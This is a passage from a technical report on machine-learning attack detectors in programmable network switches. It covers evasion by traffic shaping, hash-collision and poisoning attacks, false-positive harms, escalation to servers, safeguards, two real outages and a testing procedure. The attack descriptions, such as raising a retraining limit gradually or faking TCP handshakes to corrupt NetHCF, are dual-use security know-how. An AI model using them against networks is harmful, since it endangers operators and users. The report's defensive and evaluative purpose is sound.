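Hashing is a more general weakness. Flowrest uses a second hash to keep flows in the same slot apart, but its error rate is low only when collisions happen by chance. If a detector calculates both hashes with CRC, an attacker can work out in advance which flows will match on both, and so get the detector to mix the attacker's packets with someone else's. Ding and colleagues built INDDoS with five variants of CRC32 because their switch offered no independent hash functions. The variants differ in published settings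 and contain no secret.

Learned detectors also count packets that the receiver will discard. Malformed packets can therefore change a flow's mean packet length or the shortest gap between its packets without affecting the data the receiver accepts. Many of these detectors also have slow paths, such as Flowrest's digests and Brain-on-Switch's escalation to a server.

Escalation can also leak information. Wang and colleagues point out that delays can reveal how a switch handled a packet. Packets that wait for Brain-on-Switch's server can take up to two seconds, so an attacker who controls both ends of a connection could tell that the switch's model was uncertain. A switch that drops traffic reveals more, because attackers can see which of their connections survive.

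These are inferences from published designs. Two searches of the preprint server arXiv on 4 December 2026 for attacks on learned detectors in switches both returned the survey by Singh and colleagues. Judging by titles and excerpts, neither returned an attack carried out on switch hardware, though this may only mean that few researchers have tried. Measurements of evasion have to come from studies of classifiers that run on servers.

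### Disguising the first packets

*NetGuise* (Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2026) tested classifiers that decide from the first packets of a connection, as many switch detectors do. It studies censorship, so the "attacker" is a user who wants blocked traffic to look like an allowed application. The user's proxy and a cooperating relay beyond the censor shape the traffic in both directions. They can pad and delay packets but can't shrink, reorder, add or remove them. By default, they can increase the bytes by at most 30% and the duration by at most 50%.

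NetGuise learns how to shape traffic by training against its own classifier, without ever querying the censor's. Untargeted evasion succeeds if the censor assigns the traffic to any wrong class, while targeted evasion requires the censor to assign it to one application chosen in advance. The four classifiers in the study used up to 30 packets and had macro F1 scores above 92% on unmodified traffic.

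| Packets the sender sees before acting | Dataset | Targeted evasion | Untargeted evasion |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Past packets only | VANT, VPN traffic | 33.2% | 56.3% |
| Past packets only | UTMobileNet, mobile apps | 5.6% | 41.9% |
| All 30 packets | VANT, VPN traffic | 82.0% | 90.1% |
| All 30 packets | UTMobileNet, mobile apps | 81.8% | 89.7% |

Evasion is much harder when the proxy sees only past packets, especially on mobile traffic, where the early packets vary more. The results for past packets are averages over decisions made after 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 packets. Wu and colleagues treat the results for all 30 packets as an upper limit, because a real proxy would have to hold back the whole window before sending the first packet.

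They also adapted Amoeba, an older method that queries the classifier at every packet. Using only past packets, Amoeba had an average targeted evasion rate of 13.9% on VANT, but the rate reached 40.0% when the classifier decided after five packets. NetGuise's rate stayed between 24.8% and 37.9% at all decision points. Flowrest decides by the fourth packet, so hiding verdicts from attackers may be particularly important for detectors that decide this early.

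### From censorship to attacks

The closest parallel in intrusion detection is malware that communicates with its control server, since the attacker runs both ends. The VANT dataset groups this traffic with tunnels and proxies in one class. With all 30 packets visible, NetGuise disguised traffic from this class as streaming in 85.8% of cases and as chat in 80.2%. Streaming packets in VANT are on average 467 bytes larger, so padding removes much of the difference, while imitating chat depends more on delays.

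DDoS is different because the victim doesn't cooperate, so the attacker can shape only the traffic sent to the victim. But the attacker's flood tool generates that traffic, so the attacker can know every packet in advance, while a proxy has only past packets to work from. Neither setting in the NetGuise study matches this situation.

Delaying packets to disguise a flood also weakens it. When NetGuise had only past packets to work with on VANT, it used almost the whole delay budget and made flows last 49.9% longer. A flood with the same delays would send a third fewer packets per second from the same computers. Padding doesn't weaken a flood meant to fill a link, because it adds bytes.

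The definition of success also differs. An attacker facing a detector needs any benign label, which is easier to get than the label of one particular application out of 5 or 12. Untargeted evasion would overstate the attacker's success, because it also counts attacks that the detector labels as another kind of attack. The rates in the table therefore can't be converted into a loss of recall.

Attackers also evade detection without training a model. *Tanchun* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes floods of web requests in which attackers vary the number of bots or send fewer requests from each to resemble ordinary users. In five real attacks recorded by a commercial scrubbing system, the features of individual flows overlapped heavily with those of benign web traffic.

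### What an amplification attacker can change

In an amplification attack, reflectors generate the packets that reach the victim. The attacker chooses the reflectors, the request rate, and each request's content and source port. That source port becomes the reply's destination port. The reply's source port and format depend on the service, and its TTL depends on the server and the route. A detector should put little weight on the destination port, since the attacker can set it freely.

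The attacker can influence the reply's length only by changing the request, and shorter replies weaken the attack. In the earlier DNS example with a 64-byte request, keeping replies to 500 bytes to stay below a threshold cuts the amplification factor from 54 to 7.8, so a flood of the same size takes almost seven times as many requests. An ordinary NTP request and its reply both have a 48-byte payload, so an NTP flood that imitates ordinary replies has no amplification. Large signed DNS replies already look like ordinary traffic, so the attacker doesn't need to disguise them.

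An attacker can also use more reflectors and send fewer requests to each, which makes every flow look small. This increases the number of sources per victim, which INDDoS estimates. Carpet bombing, which spreads the flood over many victim addresses, can hide that increase as well.

Amplification also makes disruption easier. If a switch blocks the addresses of reflectors, an attacker can forge requests from a company's address to the DNS servers it relies on. The servers reply to the company, and the switch blocks the servers. Dropping only unrequested replies avoids this, but the method for matching replies to requests must also withstand forged traffic. When Hay and colleagues tested Jaqen's filter on a SmartNIC, forged replies caused it to drop more than half of the genuine ones.

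### Poisoned training data

A detector that retrains on live traffic lets attackers supply part of its training data. In a poisoning attack, the attacker sends traffic to change the next model rather than to fool the current one. Suppose a detector limits each client to 10% more than the highest rate it accepted the day before. An attacker who stays just below the limit can raise it by almost 10% a day, making it nearly 11 times as high after 25 days without raising an alarm.

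An attacker could influence the labels that the retraining systems described earlier learn from. P4Pir labels unusual packets as attacks, so an attacker could send traffic resembling a planned attack until the attack no longer looked unusual. Caravan can take its labels from a blocklist. If computers on the list imitate a video service's traffic, the next model may learn to label that service's traffic as an attack.

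Some detectors learn only from benign traffic and flag whatever differs from it. *CyberSentinel* (2024), which presents a detector for programmable switches, argues that benign traffic is easier to obtain than labelled attacks. But if an intruder is active while the operator records the training data, the model learns the intruder's traffic as normal.

The clearest example in a switch is NetHCF, one of the six applications in the study by Wang and colleagues. It learns from live traffic, without training a model, how many routers lie between each source address and the network. It then uses TTL values to recognise forged packets. To keep out false data, it learns only from connections with a complete TCP handshake. But an attacker who controls a computer inside the network can fake the handshake for any outside address. NetHCF then stores the wrong distance, blocks the address's real owner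 and accepts the attacker's forged packets.

NetHCF keeps one value per source address for the whole network, so the address's real owner loses access to every computer in that network. The server-based method that NetHCF copies keeps a value for each pair of addresses, which would limit the damage to one server.

Few studies have measured poisoning attacks on these detectors. The closest result is in Caravan, where Zhang and colleagues added errors to the training labels and found that, with enough errors, the retrained model was worse than the original. They did not choose the errors to cause harm, so an attacker who did could probably do the same damage with fewer. Limiting how many training samples come from each source address helps against an attacker using one computer, but the attacker can get around the limit by forging addresses. Keeping a set of older, checked examples in the training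 data gives the attacker less influence over the next model.

### Longer observation and retraining

Wu and colleagues also tested defences on VANT. They used the setting where NetGuise sees all 30 packets, so the evasion rates start high.

| Defence | Classifier's F1 on unmodified traffic | Targeted evasion |
|---|---:|---:|
| None, 30 packets | 97.2% | 82.4% |
| Observe 50 packets | 98.8% | 43.6% |
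| Observe 100 packets | 97.7% | 26.1% |
| Use only packet directions and timing | 62.1% | 42.3% |
| Use only packet directions | 41.5% | 2.7% |

Longer observation gives the best results here because it reduces evasion without lowering accuracy on normal traffic. But NetGuise still changed only the first 30 packets. An attacker who knows that the detector examines 100 packets could shape all of them, so the improvement may be smaller in practice. In a switch, each flow would also occupy its memory slot for longer, and a short attack could end before the verdict. NetBeacon's repeated decisions would suit this defence because they allow an early verdict and a later correction.

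Retraining on disguised traffic also helps, but less each time. Over four rounds, targeted evasion fell from 82.4% to 62.8%, 52.4%, 46.8% and 43.5%. NetGuise was also retrained in every round, which makes the test realistic. Wu and colleagues warn that a classifier trained to catch the remaining cases might block more legitimate traffic, but they did not measure this.

### Features that are hard to manipulate

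elShehaby and Matrawy (2024), in *A Novel Perturb-ability Score to Mitigate Evasion Adversarial Attacks on Flow-Based ML-NIDS*, score how easily an attacker can change each feature. The score combines five factors between 0 and 1:

PS = (PS₁ × PS₂ × PS₃ × PS₄ × PS₅)^(1/5)

The factors measure:

- whether the feature can change without breaking the attack
- how many values it can take
- how many other features change with it
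- whether the attacker can reach it
- whether changing it means altering the whole flow

The score is 0 if any factor is 0. Features that the server controls, such as the size of its packets, often score 0 because the attacker can't change them. A feature that scores 0.87 or more is considered easy to change.

If three other features are correlated with the longest gap between a client's packets, the third factor for that gap falls to 0.5 + 0.5/2³ = 0.5625. With the other factors at 1, the gap scores 0.89, so it counts as easy to change. The mean length of the client's packets, with the same number of correlated features, scores lower, at 0.78, because changing a mean requires altering many packets.

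elShehaby and Matrawy tested the idea on servers. Padding UDP packets let 39.4% of attack samples past one type of model and 38.4% past another, but had no effect on a random forest. When the detectors ignored all features that were easy or moderately easy to change, the attack failed completely. A stronger attack, which edited feature values directly, fell from 59.7% to 0%. Training the model on examples of that attack reduced its success only to 3.9%.

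A rate of exactly zero is only limited evidence of robustness, because an attack that changes only features the detector ignores can't affect the verdict. The test didn't include an attacker who targeted the features the detector uses. The score also treats all port numbers as hard to change, although the sender of a direct flood can choose its source port freely.

Dropping the vulnerable features barely reduced accuracy in this study. A neural network's F1 score on UNSW-NB15 fell from 0.956 to 0.954, whereas removing packet sizes in the NetGuise study reduced F1 from 0.972 to 0.621. The tasks differ, and separating attacks from benign traffic is often easier than identifying applications. But the detectors in this study also kept features such as the destination's region and port, which can be shortcuts specific to a dataset, so an operator should expect a larger loss than the study found.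 Replacing features with fixed values without retraining is riskier. On another dataset, it reduced one model's F1 score from 0.985 to 0.442.

This defence is harder to use in a switch. Packet lengths and the gaps between packets are among the features attackers can change most easily, and both Flowrest and Brain-on-Switch depend on them. A switch can use features written by the server only if it sees the server's traffic, and with asymmetric routing it may not.

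Coarser features are another option. Li and colleagues compared an HTTP flood with an HTTPS flood and found that four numerical features for each pair of addresses differed by 227% on average. When they reduced each feature to high, medium or low, at least three of the four features had the same level in both attacks in 63.5% of comparisons. A match-action table can assign such levels with few entries, but their detector works on flow records outside the switch. The attackers in these recordings also weren't trying to evade it.

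### Keyed hashing and forged addresses

A keyed hash mixes a secret number into the calculation, so an attacker who knows the function still can't predict cookies or collisions. In 2021, Wang and colleagues knew of no secure hash that ran on a switch chip. *Compact Data Structures for Network Telemetry* (2023) describes data-plane versions of two cryptographic functions, SipHash and AES. Both needed several passes through the pipeline, and the SipHash version could not run at line rate.

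In *SMARTCOOKIE* (2024), Yoo, Chen and Rexford presented a SYN-flood defence designed for attackers who adapt. In the code published as *SmartCookie Artifact*, the switch program calculates cookies with HalfSipHash, a smaller relative of SipHash. This addresses the forged cookies that defeated the earlier proxies. *SMARTCOOKIE* reports that the system blocked 136.9 million packets a second without loss.

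That is slightly less than one 100 Gbps port can deliver with the smallest packets, so the result doesn't show that a switch could protect all its ports at once. A detector that hashes every packet to find its flow's slot would need the function even more often. The defence may also have weaknesses. *SmartCookie Security Analysis*, by hs38Song, contains experiments, run in a software emulator, on side channels and on attacks against the defence's Bloom filter.

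Keyed hashing also doesn't stop an attacker from forging a customer's address. If a forged packet carries the same five values as the customer's flow, any hash function sends it to the same slot. For TCP, the switch can count a source's packets towards a verdict only after that source has returned a valid cookie. UDP has no handshake to carry a cookie, so a detector that blocks source addresses because of UDP traffic may be blocking someone who never sent it.

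## What harm does a wrong verdict do, and how can the response limit it?

When attacks are rare, even an accurate detector can block more legitimate flows than malicious ones. Suppose a switch handles 100,000 new flows a second and one in 10,000 is malicious. Its detector has a recall of 99% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, less than half of O'MINE's best rate. Each second, it flags an average of 9.9 of the 10 malicious flows and about 100 of the 99,990 benign ones, so its precision is about 9%. If the switch drops every flagged flow, it blocks about 360,000 legitimate flows an hour to stop about 36,000 malicious ones.

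For a recall r, a false positive rate f and a base rate b, the calculation is

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

Perfect recall would raise precision only from 9.0% to 9.1%, while lowering the false positive rate f to 0.001% would raise it to 91%. The detector needs an f about as low as the base rate, here 0.01%, for half of its attack verdicts to be right. Stefan Axelsson argued in 1999 that when attacks are rare, false alarms limit an intrusion detector's usefulness more than missed attacks do.

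### When most flows are attacks

Now suppose 90% of the 100,000 flows are malicious. The detector flags 89,100 malicious flows and 10 benign ones, which gives a precision of 99.99%. The detector is no better than before, and the switch still blocks 0.1% of benign flows. A real flood adds malicious flows to the usual traffic, so the number of blocked benign flows may not fall.

| Situation | Malicious flows per second | Benign flows per second | Benign flows blocked per second | Precision |
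|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Quiet, false positive rate 0.1% | 10 | 99,990 | 100 | 9% |
| Quiet, false positive rate 0.001% | 10 | 99,990 | 1 | 91% |
| Flood, same total traffic | 90,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 99.99% |
| Flood on top of normal traffic | 900,000 | 100,000 | 100 | 99.99% |

Some DDoS defences, such as Jaqen, act only after an alarm about traffic volume, which limits how long wrong verdicts can do harm. If floods last ten minutes a day, the detector in the example blocks 60,000 benign flows a day instead of 8.6 million.

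During a flood, blocking some legitimate traffic can also be worthwhile if it lets more of the rest through. Suppose 40 Gbps of legitimate traffic and 160 Gbps of attack traffic arrive for a 100 Gbps link. Without a detector, the switch has to discard half of all packets, including about half of the legitimate ones. A detector that removes 99% of the attack traffic reduces the load to about 42 Gbps, which fits on the link. Even with a false positive rate of 5%, legitimate users would be far better off. When there is no flood, the same false positive rate would harm users without any benefit, so high precision during floods doesn't justify continuing to block afterwards.

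The volume alarm can also be wrong. A live football match may double the traffic without any attack, and every flow the detector then blocks is legitimate. Intrusions rarely change the volume of traffic, so an intrusion detector can't rely on such an alarm and has to work at the low base rate all the time.

### What each response costs

If p is the probability that a flagged flow really is an attack, dropping it makes sense when

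p × (cost of letting an attack flow through) > (1 − p) × (cost of blocking a benign flow).

When the probability p that a flagged flow is an attack is 9%, dropping the flow is justified only if letting an attack through does about ten times as much harm as blocking a benign flow. That may be true of an exploit aimed at a payroll server, but hardly of a single packet from a port scan. The table compares dropping a flow with milder responses.

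| Response | Effect on a benign flow | Effect on an attack flow |
|---|---|---|
| Drop | the connection fails | stops it |
| Limit the rate | downloads slow down, calls lose packets | reduces it to the limit |
| Lower the priority | none while the link has room | none while the link has room |
| Divert for cleaning | extra delay, possible loss if the cleaning system also errs | stops it if the cleaning system recognises it |
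| Alert only | none | none until someone acts |

Giving flagged traffic lower priority, as ACC-Turbo does, works against floods but not intrusions, because an exploit of a few packets still gets through as long as the link has room. A rate limit shared by all flagged traffic can harm benign flows almost as much as blocking them. If the limit is 1 Gbps and a flood sends 100 Gbps, the switch drops about 99% of the packets, including most of those from a benign flow flagged by mistake. Giving each flow its own limit avoids this but uses more memory.

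Alerts do no direct harm to users, but at a precision of 9% they are of little use. The detector in the example would raise about 110 alarms a second, too many for any team to read.

The scope and length of a block matter as much as its type. Mobile operators often put many customers behind one public address, so blocking the address because of one flow can disconnect all of them. Longer blocks also leave more mistakes in force at once. If a detector makes 100 wrong verdicts a second, 60,000 mistaken blocks are in force at any moment when each block lasts ten minutes, compared with 6,000 when each lasts one minute.

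### When the blocked device is a patient monitor

A model produces the same verdict for the same features, so its mistakes tend to affect the same devices repeatedly. If wrong verdicts fell at random instead, a browser that opened 50 connections would have a 5% chance of losing at least one, and a retry would usually succeed.

Suppose a hospital network carries 200,000 benign flows, 200 of them from bedside monitors that send heart rates and oxygen levels to the nurses' station. The monitors send small packets at regular intervals, much as an infected computer does when it contacts its control server. A detector trained on office traffic could label all 200 flows as attacks and everything else correctly. Its false positive rate would be only 0.1%, but if the switch blocked the flagged flows, the nurses' station would receive no readings. A bedside monitor usually sounds its own alarm too,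 but staff in another room may not hear it.

The harm done by blocking a patient monitor's flow depends on the patient. If blocking it does 1,000 times as much harm as letting one malicious flow through, the rule above allows a drop only when p exceeds 99.9%. Even lowering the flow's priority is risky, because the monitor's readings would be among the first packets lost on a full link.

The operator can exempt the monitors with a few table entries that override the verdict. These entries should check the switch port where the packet arrived and the server it is going to, as well as the source address, because an attacker could forge a monitor's address. An exempted monitor can still become infected, but a rate limit far above its normal traffic would keep it from contributing much to a flood without affecting the readings. For suspicious traffic below that limit, an alert is safer than an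 automatic block because staff can check on the patient before they disconnect the device.

### Sending uncertain traffic to a larger model

With escalation, a second system can correct the switch's mistakes. In the quiet example, the switch flags about 110 flows a second, so a server has to examine only about one flow in 900. If the server has a recall of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%, it confirms 9.8 malicious flows and one benign flow each second, which raises precision from 9% to 91%.

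This calculation assumes that the two models make unrelated mistakes. If the server repeated 30% of the switch's false positives, precision would be only 25%. A test by Zheng and colleagues on financial trades suggests that the mistakes may be related. When the switch's model had a confidence below 0.55 in its verdict, the full model on the server was also wrong more than 30% of the time.

In the IIsy system, a random forest on the switch gives each verdict a confidence, which is high when its trees largely agree. The switch accepts verdicts above a threshold and forwards the remaining traffic to a server running a 200-tree model. On the UNSW-NB15 attack dataset, with a threshold of 0.7, the switch handled 84.5% of the traffic and the server handled the rest. Together they misclassified 1.03% of the traffic, compared with 0.49% for the server's model alone. A higher threshold reduces errors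 but sends more traffic to the server.

The table shows how much the server helped forests of different sizes at the same threshold.

| Forest in the switch | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with server | F1 alone | F1 with server |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 trees | 97.05% | 98.58% | 92.60% | 96.64% |
| 10 trees | 97.17% | 98.94% | 92.94% | 97.53% |
| 14 trees | 97.78% | 99.31% | 94.58% | 98.41% |

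Escalation to a server removed between 52% and 69% of the errors. Even the smallest forest did better with the server than the largest one did alone, so an operator short of switch memory may gain more from a server than from extra trees.

For intrusion detection, Zheng and colleagues propose that the switch let through only the traffic it confidently labels as benign. It sends everything else to the server, including traffic it confidently labels as an attack, so it never drops a legitimate flow on its own. However, the server's load rises with the attack. If 90% of flows are malicious, the server receives nearly all of them, rather than 15.5% of the traffic.

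Brain-on-Switch escalates a whole flow once it has too many ambiguous packets, and the switch then sends the flow's later packets to the server. For example, suppose the leading class has a running total of 96 after ten results, an average of 9.6 out of 15. If the threshold for that class is 11, the switch counts the packet as ambiguous.

Yan and colleagues chose the thresholds so that the switch would escalate no more than 5% of flows. Macro F1 rose on all four of their tasks as the escalated share increased from 0% to 5%. They also changed the training to penalise confidence in wrong classes, which made uncertain packets easier to identify and improved scores at the same share of escalated flows.

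Neither design can correct a high-confidence error that it doesn't escalate. If Brain-on-Switch classified a patient monitor's flow as botnet traffic with high confidence, the flow would never reach the server. To protect against false positives, an operator should therefore escalate attack verdicts as well as uncertain ones, at least for devices that must stay connected.

### When the second stage is full

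Suppose the server can classify 1,000 flows a second and the switch sends it 1,500. The backlog grows by 500 flows a second, and after ten seconds a new flow waits five seconds for its verdict.

Yan and colleagues tested their server with between 2,048 and 16,384 flows at once. With fewer than 4,096 flows, no packet waited more than two seconds, even when 10 million packets arrived each second. With 8,192 flows and 5 million packets per second, the model's calculations took about 0.6 seconds, and packets spent most of the remaining delay in a queue for the model, which adding processors would shorten.

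At 2,000 new flows a second, escalating 5% of them sends the server 100 flows a second. At 450,000 new flows a second, the highest load in the hardware test, the same rate sends it 22,500 a second, which is more than the largest burst in the server test. The F1 scores from the hardware test don't measure how late the verdicts arrive.

The 5% is a target based on training traffic, so unfamiliar traffic can exceed it. A new application may produce ambiguous packets in most of its flows, and an attacker can send such packets on purpose. The server in Brain-on-Switch holds packets until it has a verdict, so an overload delays legitimate traffic. TCP senders that receive no acknowledgement then retransmit, which adds to the load.

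A switch can avoid overloading the server by limiting how many flows it escalates each second. Sending more would delay flows that the server could otherwise classify in time. Flows above the limit keep the switch's own verdict, which is uncertain by definition, so the response should be mild. Lowering these flows' priority is a reasonable choice during a flood.

### Checks around the model

Other fields already have safeguards for models that act without supervision. *SOL* (Wang, Crankshaw and colleagues, 2022) describes a framework for small programs that manage cloud servers, for example by setting processor speeds. The framework separates the model from the code that acts on its predictions, so that code can keep working when the model is slow or broken. It also requires developers to provide several checks.

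- Before the model learns from a measurement, SOL tests whether the value is plausible and discards it if not.
- SOL regularly compares the model's performance with a minimum standard. While the model fails, SOL replaces its predictions with a safe default, but lets it continue learning so that it can recover.
- Every prediction has an expiry time. If no fresh one arrives, the program takes a safe action without it.
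- A separate check measures the effect on the server, whatever the model's accuracy, and stops the program if the effect is harmful.
- A clean-up function restores the server to its normal state, even if the program has crashed.

Wang and colleagues tested these checks by causing failures on a single server. They broke a model so that it always chose the highest processor speed, then ran a disk-bound task that gained nothing from the extra speed. Power use rose by 268% without the model check and by 18% with it. In another test, they delayed predictions by 30 seconds just as the processor became idle. A program that waited for the model used 36% more power, while SOL stopped waiting after five seconds and used 3% more.

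A memory-management test shows that the separate check on effects isn't enough by itself. When the model was wrong for a long time, that check took several minutes to bring performance back to its target. The accuracy check prevented this by withholding the model's predictions. On a deliberately difficult task, the program met its target 90% of the time with all safeguards and 66% without any.

Most of SOL's checks have an equivalent on a switch, although SOL has no attack detector and did not run on a switch. The control plane can reject a model with impossible thresholds, give every block an expiry time and provide a single command that removes all the detector's rules. Harm is more difficult to measure on a switch, because nothing in the traffic shows whether a dropped flow was benign, whereas a server can measure its own power use within seconds.

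The operator could limit the share of flows that the switch may block. If the detector normally flags 0.1% of flows and suddenly flags 5%, the switch could stop dropping traffic and only raise alerts. But during a real flood, this would stop the blocking just when it is needed. Separate limits for each destination reduce the problem, because a flood against one customer then doesn't permit more blocking for everyone else.

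### Limits, logs and rollback

*EnvelopeTC* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which manages congestion rather than attacks, restricts what a learning system can do. A central controller gives each local program an "envelope" that sets the minimum and maximum rate for a group of flows and whether the program may reroute them. The program can learn freely, but it adjusts every action to fit the envelope before carrying it out.

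Suppose three customers share a 10 Gbps link. The controller keeps 10% free and guarantees each customer 1 Gbps. It divides the remaining 6 Gbps equally, so each customer's rate can vary between 1 and 3 Gbps if demand and contracts allow. If a faulty model's output would cut one customer's rate to zero, the program sets the rate to 1 Gbps instead.

With such a minimum, a wrong verdict from an attack detector slows a customer's traffic instead of cutting it off. But if a flood shares the 1 Gbps with the customer's legitimate traffic, the flood may take almost all of it, because the minimum guarantees capacity without determining whose packets use it. Jia and colleagues similarly note that the envelope guarantees that actions stay within their limits, but not that the network meets its service targets.

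EnvelopeTC also tries new actions on a small part of the traffic, records each action and reverses those that do harm. For a detector, a useful record would include the model's version, the feature values, the verdict, the response and its expiry time. An engineer could then find out why a patient monitor lost its connection and undo every block from the same faulty model. Keeping these records would mean writing about 110 a second in the quiet example and 89,110 in the flood with 100,000 flows a second, where the switch would have to combine or sample them.

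Automatic systems can also interfere with one another. In Jia and colleagues' tests, local programs sharing a congested link changed routes back and forth 4.3 times a second. The rate fell to 0.4 when the controller decided between them. Two switches that divert the same suspicious traffic could cause similar swings.

The tests used a software switch on 1,024 rented cloud machines, so they show how the control method behaves but not how fast it would run on a switch chip. Jia and colleagues report a service-target violation rate of 6.8%, compared with 18.2% under fixed rate limits. They give no figures for how well the rollback works.

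### Two failures in large defence systems

False positive rates measure the errors of a model that is running as intended. Two large outages, neither involving a programmable switch, show what can happen when the system around a defence fails.

On 18 November 2025, websites behind Cloudflare's network began returning error pages. Cloudflare (2025) traced the outage to the system that distributes data to its bot-detection model, which scores how likely each web request is to come from a program. The model reads a file listing its features, and the network refreshes this file every few minutes to respond quickly to new bots.

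After engineers changed the permissions on a database at 11:05 UTC, the query that built the feature file returned duplicate rows. The software had reserved memory for 200 features, well above the roughly 60 in use, but the duplicates pushed the new file past that limit. Cloudflare was replacing its proxy, the software through which all requests pass, and the old and new versions failed differently.

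- The new version crashed and returned errors for all traffic that depended on the bot module.
- The old version kept running but gave every request a score of zero. Customers who blocked bots therefore blocked many legitimate visitors, while customers who didn't use the score noticed nothing.

The errors also misled the engineers, who suspected a very large DDoS attack. At first, only part of the database produced the faulty file, so every five minutes the network could receive either a good or a bad version, and it repeatedly recovered and failed. Cloudflare's status page, which runs elsewhere, happened to go down at the same time. Most traffic recovered by 14:30, after engineers stopped the automatic updates and restored an earlier file, and the last services returned to normal at 17:06.

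A retrained model can likewise exceed the fixed size of a switch's tables, so the control plane should check the model's size before writing any of it to the tables. Cloudflare plans to check its own configuration files as strictly as files from users, which would probably have stopped the faulty file. It also plans to add more kill switches that turn a feature off across the whole network, which could have shortened the outage.

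Microsoft's failure on 30 July 2024 began with a real attack. The failure affected Azure Front Door, which delivers web traffic to cloud services, and caused connection problems in several regions, according to Microsoft's *Azure Incident Retrospective* (2024). In a statement quoted by the technology news site The Stack, Microsoft said the attack had activated its DDoS protection, and that early findings suggested an error in the defences had "amplified the impact of the attack rather than mitigating it".

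A DDoS attack affected the Azure management portal and some Microsoft 365 services. Channel Futures' *Microsoft Azure Outage Caused by DDoS Attack* gives the outage's duration as about eight hours. *DDoS cyberattack affects several Microsoft services*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), reports that Microsoft's later review also acknowledged an implementation error. Microsoft's statement doesn't blame a learned model, so the incident is evidence about automatic responses in general, which can make matters worse even when a detector correctly recognises an attack.

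### Failing open, failing closed and keeping the old model

When a detector stops working, the switch can let all traffic pass (fail open) or block it (fail closed). Cloudflare's new proxy failed closed for traffic that needed the bot module. Its old proxy did nearly the same for customers who blocked bots, because a score of zero meant "bot" rather than "no score". For customers who ignored the score, the old proxy failed open. Microsoft's defences were still running but causing harm, so choosing between failing open and failing closed would not have been enough without a way to turn them off.

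The base rate helps to compare failing open with failing closed. Suppose a detector fails for three hours in the quiet example. Failing open lets through about 108,000 malicious flows, as would a switch with no detector. Failing closed blocks about 1.08 billion benign flows, so it is worthwhile only if one malicious flow does at least as much harm as losing about 10,000 benign ones.

For most links, that favours failing open. During a flood, however, failing open may let the attack fill the link, and failing closed blocks everyone, which is what the attacker wanted. A fixed rate limit on traffic to the victim is a better fallback than either. Operators can also choose different fallbacks for different kinds of traffic. A hospital might fail open for readings from patient monitors and fail closed for remote connections that can change infusion pump settings.

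An attacker who can crash the detector can get past it if it fails open, or shut down the network if it fails closed. The detector therefore needs protection against overload and malformed input under either setting.

The last model that worked is often the safest fallback. Cloudflare recovered by returning to an earlier file, and EnvelopeTC continues within its last valid limits when it loses the controller. After 500 milliseconds without an update, it stops making route changes but still adjusts rates and priorities. A switch can easily keep classifying packets with its old model, because its tables remain in the data plane when the control plane fails, but the model can't adapt to new traffic.

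The control plane usually removes existing blocks, so if it crashes, a ten-minute block could last until someone repairs the system. The switch can prevent this by storing an expiry time with each block and checking it in the data plane. It also needs a separate code for "no verdict". Registers usually start at zero, so if zero meant "attack", every empty slot would count as an attack, much as Cloudflare's missing scores did.

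## What should an operator test before relying on one?

An operator should test a learned detector on the traffic it will handle, first offline, then on the switch without blocking anything, and finally on a small share of live traffic. The published results for Flowrest, Brain-on-Switch, SpliDT and immUNITY can't replace these tests, because they come from replayed or simulated traffic. None covers a switch in a production network blocking traffic based on a trained model's classification.

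The AmLight study comes closest to a production test because its telemetry came from switches in daily use, but Sahin and colleagues tried automatic detection only on a testbed and didn't block any traffic. About 1% of the benign packets waited more than 12 minutes to be classified, even though the packet rate was far below that of a real attack. They plan to run a trial next in a limited part of the production network.

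### What guidance exists

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why operators rarely used machine learning to detect intrusions when it worked well in other fields. Part of their answer was what they called the "semantic gap". A model can detect unusual traffic, but the operator needs to know whether it is harmful. They also pointed to the diversity of real traffic, which makes it hard to transfer a threshold from an experiment to a live network.

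*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common mistakes and found at least three in every paper. Sampling bias, where the data don't represent what the system will meet in practice, affected 90% of the papers at least partly. Data snooping, where training uses information that wouldn't be available in practice, affected 73%.

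They also contacted 135 of the papers' authors. Of the 49 who replied, 92% agreed that security papers often test systems only in the laboratory, and 77% agreed that they often ignore the base rate. The replies covered only 13 of the 30 papers, and authors who accepted the criticism may have been more willing to answer.

The more recent *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) lists the same mistakes and also recommends studying them before designing an experiment, rather than doing any amount of extra tuning.

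*Benchmarking Methodology for Network Security Device Performance* (Balarajah, Rossenhoevel and Monkman, 2023) is a method for testing firewalls and intrusion prevention systems, published as RFC 9411 by the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body. Its performance tests exclude learned detectors, and under the method testers should turn off such features if a device has them. An operator can borrow parts of the method but can't use it to certify a learned detector.

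The following procedure fills the gap.

| Step | Purpose | Measurement | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the job | set limits before seeing results | flows per hour, harm per wrong block | written limits that the affected departments accept |
| 2. Test offline | see whether the model beats a simple rule | recall at the permitted false positive rate | better than the best rule on later traffic |
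| 3. Compare model and switch | find conversion faults | differing verdicts on the same packets | an explanation for every difference |
| 4. Load the switch | find errors that appear when it is full | packet loss and errors during a flood | no added loss, false positives within the limit |
| 5. Attack it and break it | find what an opponent or a fault can cause | evasion, disruption, recovery time | planned fallback every time, no protected device cut off |
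| 6. Run in shadow mode | measure errors on live traffic | checked samples of verdicts | upper estimate of wrong blocks within the limit |
| 7. Block a small share | find harm caused by blocking itself | failed connections, number of blocks | no rise in failures, working rollback |
| 8. Monitor | notice when earlier results expire | regular samples and test attacks | limits still hold |

No publication sets out this sequence. Step 2 and the hostile-traffic tests in step 5 follow Arp and colleagues, and step 4 adapts parts of RFC 9411. The other steps, the order and all the numerical limits are this report's synthesis of the failures and safeguards described earlier.

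### Step 1: Define the job and the tolerable harm

Suppose a hospital wants a detector for scans and botnet traffic at the edge of its network, where 2,000 new flows arrive each second. It allows the switch to block a single flow for one minute, but never a whole address, and it exempts patient monitors. It accepts at most 72 wrongly blocked flows an hour. Since nearly all flows are benign, this limit determines the permitted false positive rate:

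72 / (2,000 × 3,600) = 0.001%

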